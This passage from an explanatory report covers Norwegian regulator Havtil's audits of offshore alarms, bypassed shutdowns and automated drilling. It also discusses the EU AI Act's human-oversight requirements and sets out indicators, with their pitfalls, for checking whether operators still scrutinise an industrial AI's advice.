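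The Vår Energi case began at an earlier stage, when Havtil audited the company's plans for automated drilling in December 2025. The audit found nonconformities in qualification, analyses and the handling of nonconformities (Havtil, 2026). On 5 February 2026, Havtil ordered the company to present a binding plan within two weeks and to complete the qualification before using the systems. The notice of the order does not report an outcome either.

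The second order should be easier to comply with because Vår Energi can still change the design or decline to use the system, whereas Equinor had to qualify software that crews were already using on many rigs. Johnsen and colleagues give the example of a change that costs 10 to 100 dollars during analysis and 10,000 to 100,000 dollars once the system is in operation. The figures are rough, but the increase explains why a company with a finished product is reluctant to reconsider the design.

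### Valemon and the barriers behind the operator

The March 2026 audit of the remotely operated Valemon platform is directly relevant to the example, which has similar staffing, although the audit did not concern AI. Valemon's operators in Bergen also monitor Hywind Tampen, a floating wind farm with 11 turbines, through a separate system with its own screens and alarms. Havtil's *Tilsyn med Valemon* (2026), the full audit report, lists five nonconformities.

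Equinor counted the platform's alarms without adding those from the wind farm, so it didn't know how many alarms its operators received. The platform alone exceeded the company's limit for standing alarms. Equinor had granted itself an exemption in 2023 and extended it several times without adding new measures. Some screens still showed connections to Heimdal, a platform that no longer existed.

Protection meant to work without the operator had also weakened. Equinor had bypassed a low-pressure shutdown in the water injection system for several years to avoid frequent stops, because the normal pressure had dropped close to the shutdown limit. It had not assessed whether it still needed the shutdown, what should replace it, or whether to change the limit.

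Equinor also had to test the valves that protect the inlet separator from overpressure twice a year. It carried out both tests, but so close together that up to ten months could pass before the next one. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate and every test reveals them, the average probability that a valve is faulty is proportional to the sum of the squared intervals between tests. This sum is 72 (36 + 36) for two six-month intervals and 104 (100 + 4) for intervals of ten and two months, so the uneven spacing makes a valve 44 per cent more likely to fail when needed.

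Havtil (2026) asked Equinor to explain by 19 June 2026 how it would deal with the findings, and its summary doesn't report what followed. The audit is a warning for the separator company, whose case for letting the AI choose the level holds only as long as the shutdown valves are tested on time and the shutdown is not bypassed.

Other audits found similar problems. In May 2026, Havtil ordered Equinor to reduce the number of new alarms at Johan Sverdrup by 31 August 2027. It also found that the company had not dealt with an earlier alarm nonconformity in the way it had reported. At Martin Linge, according to Havtil, Equinor had extended an exemption for the alarm system five times since April 2023. In 2025, Havtil found that the alarm system and screens at Åsgard B were inadequate. In the Fram Sør development, which is not yet in operation, Havtil (2026) found that the process safety system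 was not independent enough of the process control system.

Johnsen and colleagues quote a 2024 analysis by Bergh and colleagues that found a lack of focus on human factors in both development projects and operations. The audits are consistent with this finding but don't independently support it, because Linn Iren Vestly Bergh took part in those of Transocean Enabler and Askepott. Havtil also chooses where to audit, and most of these cases concern Equinor, which operates much of the Norwegian shelf, so they can't show how common the problems are. The audits do show that a known problem can go unresolved for years while the paperwork around it remains in order.

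### What the rules require

None of the Norwegian provisions that Havtil applied in these cases depends on whether the software counts as AI. They concern new technology, screens, alarms and work in general:

| Provision | What it requires | Where Havtil found a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities Regulations, section 9 | Criteria for developing, testing and using new technology, and a qualification that shows it can meet the requirements | Askepott, Vår Energi |
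| Facilities Regulations, section 21 | Screens and controls that reduce the risk of mistakes and give information simply and quickly | Transocean Enabler, Askepott, Valemon |
| Facilities Regulations, section 34a | Alarms that people can perceive and deal with in the time that safe operation requires | Transocean Enabler, Askepott, Johan Sverdrup, Valemon |
| Activities Regulations, section 21 | Competent personnel | Transocean Enabler, Askepott |
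| Activities Regulations, section 24 | Procedures that fulfil their purpose | Transocean Enabler, Askepott |
| Activities Regulations, section 33 | Work organised to avoid harmful strain and reduce the chance of errors | Transocean Enabler, Askepott |
| Management Regulations, section 22 | Correcting nonconformities, checking the effect and compensating until then | Askepott, Johan Sverdrup |

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but this requirement is weak protection by itself, since warning people in the life-support experiments did little to make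 them check.

An industrial system can become high-risk in two ways. It can serve as a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It can also be a product, or a safety component of one, that certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess. The duties were postponed and now apply from 2 December 2027 to the first group and from 2 August 2028 to the second.

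The separator's AI probably falls outside both groups because it optimises production, other equipment performs the shutdowns, and oil production is not on the infrastructure list. An AI that could shut down a gas supply system to protect it would be a much clearer case for inclusion. It is debatable whether "supply" includes offshore gas production, so a company with a gas platform should get legal advice.

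Some of the software in the audits may not be AI as the Act defines it. The definition, which Johnsen and colleagues reproduce, covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Drilling Contractor's *PV Drilling rolls out NOV automation platform on three rigs* describes Novos as a control layer that follows preset scenarios, with a separate AI tool for optimisation. A driller who has to take over from Novos faces much the same problem whether or not it counts as AI.

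Norway is not in the EU, so the Act binds companies there only once it is part of both Norwegian law and the European Economic Area agreement, which extends the EU's internal market to Norway. Companies should check that both conditions are met before relying on the two dates. The petroleum regulations already apply and cover most of what Article 14 requires.

### Indicators, and how they mislead

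A company should notice without a regulator's help that an alarm has been active for months. It can track a few indicators itself, but each can look good while the arrangement gets worse.

| Indicator | How it can mislead | What to look at as well |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that crews catch in the simulator | Crews expect errors there, and the numbers are small | Errors that someone discovers later in normal operation |
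| Share of the AI's advice that operators accept | A high share can mean good advice or no checking | How much of the accepted advice was wrong |
| Alarms per operator per hour | The count can omit a system or a busy period | Every system the operator watches, and the worst ten minutes |
| Time in manual mode | It can reflect practice, distrust or pressure to work faster | The reason for each change of mode |
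| Number of safety tests completed | Two tests can fall in the same month | The longest gap between tests, and the age of every bypass |
| Number of nonconformities closed | Someone may have closed them on a supplier's promise | Whether anyone measured the effect of the correction |

The alarm count on Askepott had several of these weaknesses. KCA Deutag sampled one week a year and didn't specify whether the rig had to be drilling that week. It left out some of the systems in the cabin, and it counted alarms for the cabin as a whole, not for each operator.

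The share of accepted advice is easy to collect but hard to interpret. While the separator's AI is in advisory mode, the attentive operator from the vigilance example accepts about 95 per cent of its recommendations. An operator who has learned to want stronger evidence before rejecting one accepts 99 per cent, and an operator who no longer reads them accepts all. A better AI would also raise the figure. To tell why the figure is high, the company has to find out which recommendations were wrong, for instance by replaying the recorded data in a simulator without AI.

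A spot check won't be enough. At 72 recommendations per shift, the operators see about 4,300 a month, of which about four are wrong. A random sample of 100 would have a less than 10 per cent chance of including a wrong one. The company should therefore replay all the recommendations automatically, or concentrate on nights when the AI is most likely to fail, such as those when a well restarts after a long standstill.

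Planted errors give the most direct measure of how well crews catch errors, but the company plants them only in the simulator, so it gets few results. With one error per session, seven crews produce seven results a quarter. If crews catch 90 per cent of errors on average, they will still catch five or fewer in about 15 per cent of quarters. One poor quarter is therefore a reason to study the failed runs, but it is not enough to conclude that the crews have declined. Two poor quarters in a row would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The company decides before start-up that if this happens, it will take the level set point away from the AI until it has found the reason, because that decision will be much harder once production depends on the software.
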